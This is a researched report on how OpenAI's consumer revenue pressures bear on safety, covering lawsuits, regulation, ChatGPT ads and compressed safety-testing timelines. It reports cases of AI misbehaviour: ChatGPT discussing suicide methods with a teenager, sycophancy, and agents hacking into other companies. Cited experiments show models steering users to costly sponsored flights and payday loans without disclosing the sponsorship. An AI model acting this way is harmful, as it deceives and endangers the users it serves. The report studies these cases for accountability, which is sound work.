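In August 2025 Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI could do things that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals. His example of something it had resisted was a "sex bot avatar", according to Fortune (2025). In October, the month of the growth alarm, he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, ending a ban that dated from the dispute over Replika. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and defended the decision as a matter of adults' freedom.

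Much of what is known about the plan's collapse comes from Wall Street Journal reporting, which The Decoder summarized in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, and he announced the plan without first telling his staff. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being. When it briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, every member objected. They expected users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get around the age checks. One warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had formed intense bonds with ChatGPT before they died. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

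OpenAI planned to use software to estimate which users were old enough for erotica, but the software at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million minors access. Engineers also found it hard to train a model to write erotica without producing illegal scenarios.

OpenAI postponed the launch of adult content in ChatGPT in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. By then some investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*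 (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

This case supports both sides of the argument about consumer revenue. OpenAI pursued the plan partly because it hoped to gain users and revenue, and did not drop it when the experts it had chosen as advisers unanimously objected. But concern for the company's reputation, which its investors and business customers shared, helped stop the plan before anyone was hurt. The investors' objection was also about money, and depended on the potential gain being small. It is much less clear whether they would have objected to a feature that doubled the number of subscribers.

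### The Raine family's suit and the cases that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations had become but never ended them, because the company put engagement and session length above his safety. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they point out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material in this way. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, also said that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market to win the AI race.

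OpenAI replied in November that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His family says ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. Both counts could be correct. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, so ChatGPT might have recommended help many times and behaved dangerously at other times.

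ChatGPT kept talking to Raine, but this does not prove that OpenAI wanted longer sessions. A careful company might also choose not to cut off a teenager in crisis, because doing so could be dangerous. To support the claim about engagement, the family would need records of why OpenAI chose not to end such conversations, which they could obtain through the lawsuit.

That process is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with others that accuse ChatGPT of encouraging delusions or suicide. The combined cases numbered 13, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though other accounts put the number at 12. In August the judge now in charge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability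 cases* (2026). More families have sued since, including one whose 15-year-old died, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs.

State governments began suing OpenAI in June 2026, starting with Florida, and eight more states followed on October 14. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Oregon sued over child safety in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

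OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules that apply to every AI company (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Its strongest evidence for those protections is ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026. All the incidents in the eight suits may date from before the launch (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). But ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it, and the group called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

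The states' complaints also cover AI agents that hacked into other companies, and Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states blame all of this on the pursuit of profit. But their evidence about engagement concerns a chatbot that flattered people, and doesn't explain why an agent broke into another company's systems. That failure could just as well have happened at a lab with only business customers.

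### What regulators asked for

Two public bodies acted within seven weeks of the Raine suit. On September 11, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies to provide information on chatbots that act as companions. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. It was using its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

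In October, California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, which regulates companion chatbots and took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to prevent chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to encourage more use, but legislators removed that part. The final law addresses some harms of heavy use but leaves companies free to encourage it.

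In a December 2025 letter, 42 state and territorial attorneys general asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" (Attorneys General, 2025). They also asked the companies to name executives responsible for sycophancy and to judge staff and leaders on safety outcomes "instead of just user growth or revenue". They wanted safety tests before release, independent audits and recalls of products that companies couldn't fix.

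Several of these requests, including the one about revenue, appear almost word for word in a list that three former federal officials had published through Georgetown Law five weeks earlier. That list also asked companies to make sure that executives' pay did not reward design choices that increase retention but reduce safety, a request the attorneys general left out.

Holmström and Milgrom's model supports both separating the decisions and rewarding safety work, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had really done either. OpenAI could give its safety team formal independence and still decide close cases by the product team's numbers. A better test would be to ask, as Georgetown Law suggested, how often safety reviews had overruled plans to make money in the past year.

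The attorneys general gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to the changes, but the letter has no legal force. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, it is mainly a warning that states can cite later in court. Six of the nine states that sued OpenAI in October and November 2026 (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana, Oregon and West Virginia) had signed the letter, so they can cite it fairly easily.

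In their letter, the attorneys general cited OpenAI's own explanation of the April 2025 update as evidence that training on thumbs-up ratings can produce dangerous flattery. Companies may publish less about future mistakes if they expect their explanations to be used this way.

### Which changes came before the lawsuits, and which cost usage

| Change | Date | Before or after the Raine suit | Known cost in usage |
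| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 becomes the default | August 7, 2025 | Before | Turley said it wasn't connecting with users |
| Parental controls, including hours when parents can block access | September 2025 | After | No public figure |
| Better handling of distress in GPT-5 | October 2025 | After | No public figure |
| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 | After | Affected 0.1% of users a day |
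| OpenAI shelves erotic content | March 2026 | After | Growth that never came, probably small |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 18, 2026 | After | No public figure |

OpenAI made the change that seems to have cost it the most before anyone had sued it over a user's death, which counts against the view that it protects users only when courts force it to. But families had already sued another chatbot company, Character Technologies, and newspapers had been reporting on users' delusions since June. OpenAI may also not have expected so many people to dislike GPT-5, as Altman's reversal within days suggests, in which case it did not choose to accept the loss.

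Most of the later changes apply to particular groups or situations and probably reduce overall usage very little. Few adults will use ChatGPT less because parents can lock teenagers out at night. The timing suggests that lawsuits sped up some of these changes. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls the following month. By March 2026, it was telling investors that the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business, so harm to users had become a financial risk that its finance staff could weigh against growth.

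The teen version of ChatGPT is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, according to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. Elgan argues that OpenAI could make the chatbot equally safe for adults but doesn't because the harms are profitable. OpenAI probably could extend this particular limit to adults, since it trains both versions. Its motive is harder to establish, because some OpenAI employees have argued since the Replika dispute that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI could help settle the question of motive by giving some adults the teen version's limits on emotional language in an A/B test and publishing how many fewer of them came back.

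## Advertising in ChatGPT and OpenAI's hardware device

Before 2026, OpenAI paid for the computing power to answer free users' questions and usually earned nothing from them. Advertising now pays for some of those questions. OpenAI is also developing a speaker that would put ChatGPT permanently in people's homes. Advertising and the speaker both give the company reasons to care how people use ChatGPT that a flat monthly fee does not.

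### What an extra conversation is worth

Advertisers can pay for views of an ad, clicks on it, or results that follow a click, such as purchases. By August 2026, most campaigns in ChatGPT paid for clicks or results, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore earns little from conversations unrelated to buying anything. SE Ranking, a search marketing company, tried 50,000 prompts and found ads on only 25% to 30% of commercial questions (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

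Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conversation costs OpenAI 1 cent in computing power, 2% of people who see an ad click on it, and each click earns $3. If ads appear in 27% of shopping conversations, the average shopping conversation brings in about 1.6 cents in ad revenue.

| One more conversation | Income | Computing cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber without ads, any subject | 0 | 1.0 cent | −1.0 cent |
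| Free user, shopping | 1.6 cents | 1.0 cent | +0.6 cents |
| Free user, anything else | 0 | 1.0 cent | −1.0 cent |

On these numbers, OpenAI makes money when someone asks about mattresses and loses money when someone talks about a breakup. If one conversation in ten is about shopping, the average conversation brings in only 0.16 cents, so OpenAI would still lose money if all kinds of use grew equally. If the computing cost fell to 0.1 cents per conversation, the average conversation would make a small profit, and OpenAI would have a reason to want more use overall. Even before then, it has some reason to encourage daily use, because daily users are more likely to turn to ChatGPT when they want to buy something.

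*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of a company that sells both ads and subscriptions. In this analysis, ads can make an answer less useful or less trusted, but they also give the company some reason to improve its free AI model, because a more capable model can better identify what a shopper wants, which makes its ads more valuable.

### From "last resort" to a $3 billion pace

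In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling". *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) contrasts these phrases with the industry's recent experiments in sponsored content.

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers in the United States, on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's need for capital explains the decision better than imitation of its closest rival, Google, which had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and was projecting capital spending of $115 billion by 2029, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

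The ad test began on February 9. Within six weeks it had passed $100 million in annualized revenue and 600 advertisers, and OpenAI had hired David Dugan, a former Meta ads executive, to lead the business, according to Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. In May, OpenAI let businesses start buying ads directly. By August 31, it had reached $1 billion in annualized ad revenue, with tens of thousands of advertisers, and was showing ads in more than 40 countries. EconoTimes reports that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion just before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

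The ad business has been smaller so far than these figures suggest. If revenue grew steadily between them and stays at the $3 billion annual pace through December, OpenAI will earn about $900 million from ads in 2026, less than 3% of the $35 billion it expects in total revenue. It can meet its year-end target of $2.5 billion, which SiliconANGLE reported in August, only if the target refers to annualized revenue.

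Even at the $3 billion pace, ads bring in about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96. For now, OpenAI earns far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing that user more ads.

### OpenAI's advertising rules and the current product

Fidji Simo set out five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI added details in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) when the test began, and its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes how ads worked by October 2026.

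| Subject | Rule in January and February 2026 | Practice by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | Ads don't influence answers and are labeled and separate | Same promise; OpenAI is also testing ads while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Conversations | OpenAI never sells them or shows them to advertisers | Same promise |
| Choice of ad | The most relevant ad comes first | Relevance and advertisers' bids both count |
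| Excluded topics | Health, mental health, politics and similar subjects | Personal health, mental health, politics and similar subjects |
| Ages | Logged-in adults only | No ads for accounts identified as under 18, but some for logged-out users |
| Control | Users can turn off personalization | Same promise |
| Use | OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | Same promise |

The rule on answers matters most and is the hardest to check. OpenAI says its ads run on separate systems and that ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. There is no public evidence that an advertiser has changed one of ChatGPT's answers, but *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't audit the answers for a subtle bias toward some products. Outsiders can study the ads themselves more easily. *Understanding the beginning of advertising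 on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined on a large scale who sees them.

Advertising could also affect answers even if advertisers had no control over them. Suppose OpenAI A/B tests two models, and one more often ends its answers by offering to compare products. Its users would have more shopping conversations and see more ads. If OpenAI considered ad revenue when choosing between the models, it would have a reason to pick that one. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness should prevent this, but the five principles don't cover which metrics staff may look at when choosing a model.

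OpenAI says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. But OpenAI's own system uses the current conversation to choose an ad, and if personalization is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user and the ads they have clicked on. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting. By August advertisers could also use "custom audiences", which in online advertising are usually lists of people a business already knows. Whether custom audiences fit that promise depends on how small an audience an advertiser can choose.

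OpenAI also advertises its own products elsewhere, and in an April 30 email it told users that it now shares their cookie IDs and email addresses with advertising partners for this purpose. WIRED found the setting on for two free accounts but not for paying users, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. OpenAI says it doesn't share chats this way, which would be consistent with its promise about conversations, but free users had to find the setting and turn it off to stop the sharing.

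The default for personalized ads seems to depend on where people live. Personalization was on by default when the US test began, according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), which cites OpenAI's help pages. Users later received a notice that OpenAI would ask them to opt in before personalizing ads, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. That notice may have been for Europe, where OpenAI did not offer personalized ads at first. Free users can avoid ads altogether if they accept fewer messages and give up some tools, such as image generation.

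*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI now accepts some health and finance advertisers and that it changed its ad rules four times between March and mid-August. OpenAI still says that it keeps ads away from conversations about a user's own health. Its ad policies define "personal vulnerability" broadly, to include grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. However, software has to recognize these situations, and a person looking for a cheap apartment may not mention that they are about to lose their current one.

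The age rule also has a gap, because children can see ads when they use ChatGPT without logging in, where OpenAI has no account to check for their age. OpenAI says the ads shown to logged-out users are suitable for all audiences. For logged-in users, it relies partly on age-prediction software, whose errors had already been a problem for its planned erotic content.

OpenAI could keep its promise not to optimize for time spent while trying to increase daily users, conversations or ad clicks. It had set a target for daily users three months before it made the promise. Facebook similarly accepted less time on its site in 2018 while it pursued comments and reshares.

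The same principle puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. In August OpenAI called protecting people's trust its "North Star", but in December its president told staff to treat near-term revenue as the main metric. A company can keep its promises while pursuing a revenue target, but the public evidence on trust consists of statements without figures. In March, for example, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics".

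### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig worked at OpenAI for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on February 9, the day the ad test began, and explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Hitzig thought that advertising based on what people had already told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them. She also did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. But she accepted that AI is expensive to run, and Futurism quotes her as writing, "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical."

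OpenAI's leaders defended advertising that month mainly as a way to pay for free access. Altman wrote that "everyone deserves to use AI" in reply to Anthropic, which had mocked ChatGPT's ads and promised to keep its own chatbot free of them. According to AIChief, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that "ads done right can be additive" and asked for a few months to improve them. Neither statement addresses Hitzig's concern, because a company can provide free access and still misuse what people tell it.

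The changes since February partly support her distrust. OpenAI has not withdrawn its promises on answers and conversations, but it has relaxed several related details, each time in a way that brings in more advertisers or more money. No public evidence shows that it has used anyone's personal history to manipulate them, so that part of her warning remains a prediction.

### Experiments with sponsored chatbots

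OpenAI says it keeps advertisers' interests out of ChatGPT's answers. Several experiments have tested what other arrangements would do.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require each model to favor airlines that paid the company a commission. The model had to recommend one of two flights to a user, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

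Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended it less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often.

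In another test, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time and didn't disclose the sponsorship in 89% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus didn't disclose it in 98%. The models didn't state anything false about either flight, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Few users would think to ask for one unless they suspected a bias.

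The most worrying result involved payday lenders, which offer short-term, expensive loans. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote these lenders, then had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models named a lender or this kind of loan in all 200 trials, and the ten others did so in 95.8% of trials. The researchers did not test the comparison table in this experiment. They found that small choices in how they ran and scored the tests could change a result by tens of percentage points, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern.

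An ad may influence a model even when it is clearly labeled. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that, in a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians, a labeled drug ad raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. This is a good reason to keep ads out of the model's input, as OpenAI says it does by default.

Salvi and colleagues tested how sponsorship affects people's choices by having 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book from a large catalog, with a fifth of the books chosen at random as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page and others talked to one of five leading models. The table shows how many picked a sponsored book and how accurately they identified the promoted books afterward (people who noticed no bias scored zero).

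| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, but telling the chatbot to persuade people had a large one. Labels and a warning reduced that effect by less than six points, which could be due to chance. ChatGPT's current design, which places an ad below an independent answer, is closer to the neutral chatbot. This suggests that keeping ads separate from answers protects users much more than labeling them "Sponsored" does. If OpenAI let advertisers influence the answers, labeling those answers would do little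 to protect users.

The stakes in this experiment were low, and a chatbot promoting an expensive loan could do far more damage. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others, and people the chatbot persuaded were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points.

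### A speaker that may feel alive

In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy io, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. Another startup, iyO, then sued over the name. io's Tang Tan told the court that the first device would be neither an earpiece nor a wearable. In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it would not use the name "io" and would not ship a device before the end of February 2027.

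The rest of the design is known mainly from news reports. In February, The Information reported that the first product would probably be a smart speaker with a camera that learns about its users and their surroundings, and that OpenAI was also working on a lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July, Bloomberg described a screenless speaker with a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). By August, the speaker was reported to be doughnut-shaped and to cost at least $300, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). The American Bazaar's *OpenAI expands into consumer hardware with AI-powered smart speaker plans* (2026) gives 2027 as the launch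 year. As of December 2026, OpenAI has no device on sale, so any risk from it is a prediction.

OpenAI would have to sell about 22 million speakers at $300 each to take in what it agreed to pay for io, even before manufacturing costs. It probably hopes to earn more from how owners use ChatGPT after the sale. People may find it harder to use ChatGPT less when it is always on in their kitchen than when it is an app they can close.

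The speaker's reported design could also make lonely people more dependent on it. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* that OpenAI wants it to feel like a physical version of ChatGPT. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*, describes a "humanlike home companion" that learns its owner's habits. But a more engaging voice had no main effect in OpenAI's trial with MIT, so a more lifelike device won't necessarily harm the average owner. That trial did not test a device that moves and can see the room.

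Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera and a built-in assistant, show how privacy on such a device can change after people have bought it. In April 2025 Meta told owners that AI features using the camera would stay on unless they turned off the "Hey Meta" voice command. It also removed the option to stop it from storing their voice recordings, which it can keep for up to a year and use to improve its products. Owners could still delete recordings afterward. People who have paid hundreds of dollars for glasses have more reason to put up with a change like this than subscribers, who can cancel. OpenAI could be tempted to make similar changes to its own device, because recordings from people's homes would help it improve its models.

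A device launch is also harder to postpone than a chatbot update. A lab can easily hold back an update on the morning of its release, but a hardware company orders parts and books factory time months in advance. This difficulty in postponing is the only feature of the speaker that could plausibly affect catastrophic-risk safety. If OpenAI wanted to launch the speaker with a new frontier model, the factory schedule could become a deadline for the people testing that model. OpenAI could avoid this by shipping the speaker with a model it had already tested and switching to the new one later.

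## Release dates and the time given to safety testing

Safety testers can face a deadline they can't move because of a hardware schedule or because an executive has fixed the launch date. OpenAI's testers have complained about fixed launch dates since 2024. Many of the tests before a major release check for catastrophic risks, so consumer revenue could most plausibly weaken catastrophic-risk safety by cutting the time for these tests. There is good evidence that OpenAI has hurried some of them, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of consumers.

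### What has to happen before a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that might kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger much worse, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

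Before release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attack on the model by human experts, or an outside evaluation. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff must also report on the safeguards against misuse and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's executives can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

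The automated tests mainly need computing power. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks that each take the model an hour. One copy of the model would need six weeks, but 1,000 copies running at once would finish in an hour. Money can't shorten the other steps in this way. A laboratory study that gives beginners eight weeks to attempt a procedure takes eight weeks. Outside testers have to learn how a model behaves, write tests to suit it and rerun the ones that break. When they find a hole in the safeguards, the lab has to fix it, and someone then has to check the fix.

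A launch date can leave outside assessors too little time to check a model's final safeguards. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every serious, verified method of getting the model to help with cyberattacks. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not properly verify this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI has since asked outside assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Assessors also need time after the fix to check that it works.

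### How long testers have had

Labs don't publish full calendars of their tests, so the known figures come from different kinds of sources and measure different things. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 come from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The figure for GPT-4o comes from a 2024 Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted.

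miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected most of the others from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that labs publish about their models. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are outside organizations that test models. The dates for GPT-6 Astra come from two company statements, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

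| Model | Time | What the time covers | Whose figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Testing in general | Press report (The Decoder) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests | People familiar with the matter and a company representative (Sun Journal) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About a week | Most of METR's work | METR (miclchen) |
| o3 (April 2025) | Days | Tests by staff and outside groups | People familiar with the tests (The Decoder) |
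| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Under a week | Tests by Apollo Research and the UK institute | Stein et al. (miclchen) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | METR's evaluation | METR (miclchen) |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Eight days | SecureBio's biology tests | OpenAI's system card (miclchen) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 27 days | From finding that it might be Critical to release | Company statements (OpenAI) |

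The fall from six months to one week overstates the cut in testing time because the two figures cover different work. GPT-4's six months cover testing in general, while GPT-4o's week covers only the new catastrophic-risk tests. Outside experts had already found weaknesses in earlier versions of GPT-4o, and more than 70 of them helped assess its risks, according to OpenAI. Despite GPT-4's longer testing period, Microsoft gave the model to some Bing users without the required review.

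Still, some testers thought they had too little time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one who called the 2025 cuts reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework, which describes what OpenAI will test but sets no minimum number of days for testing.

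### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date, according to three people familiar with the matter who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. One of the three complained that it did so "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and said, "We basically failed at the process."

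OpenAI's account is broadly similar. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them, but the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held rehearsals, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

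In April the team had also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already gone through the same tests. This made the fixed date much less dangerous, because OpenAI could respond to a bad result without delaying the launch. But testing comes last, so any delay in finishing a model leaves less time for testing unless the launch is delayed too. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

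Outsiders waited longer for the full results. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, almost three months after the launch.

More time for these tests would probably not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery of users, the harm it became known for, unless OpenAI had used the time to write a test for it. The testers were looking for catastrophic risks, and they expected the model to pass. Even a year later, OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release.

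OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google. If that is true, OpenAI hurried because of a rival, though the two companies were competing partly for the same chatbot users.

### The GPT-5.2 decision

In December 2025, OpenAI's executives overruled some employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 "to make it better", according to Schechner and colleagues. Those improvements could have included making it safer, but the people who described the dispute didn't say so. The decision is evidence that executives cared about the release date, but only weak evidence that they put it ahead of safety.

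OpenAI released the model on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1 and ten days after Altman's code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had been building the model for many months (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). OpenAI also told reporters that it developed several releases at the same time (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

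A group of customers, including the businesses Harvey, Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom, had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which would mean it was complete before the code red. Executives hoped the model would give OpenAI momentum among coding and business customers in particular. So in the clearest known case of executives refusing to move a release date, they don't seem to have been thinking mainly of consumers.

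Simo also said that GPT-5.2 did better on self-harm and emotional reliance. If OpenAI's measurements are right, releasing it on schedule gave users a safer model sooner. The measurements don't show whether another few weeks would have made it safer still.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

OpenAI's safety framework makes explicit allowance for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first:

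- rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to back this up

The reasoning is that OpenAI's refusals protect few people once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50% (these numbers are invented). A well-informed attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI could drop to 80% without changing much. But if a third lab releases a model that stops 20%, OpenAI could meet the last condition at 30%. Only its own judgment about overall risk would keep it from going that low. That judgment would also have to account for attackers who only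 try ChatGPT.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI does not mention using the clause in its public accounts of the GPT-6 Astra launch.

OpenAI wrote that a rival's behavior could change its safeguards, but wrote nothing comparable about customers. This is some of the best evidence for the competition explanation, though the clause applies to safeguards and does not let OpenAI skip tests to keep up. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company can now improve its models more often and has built automated tests to keep pace.

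### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

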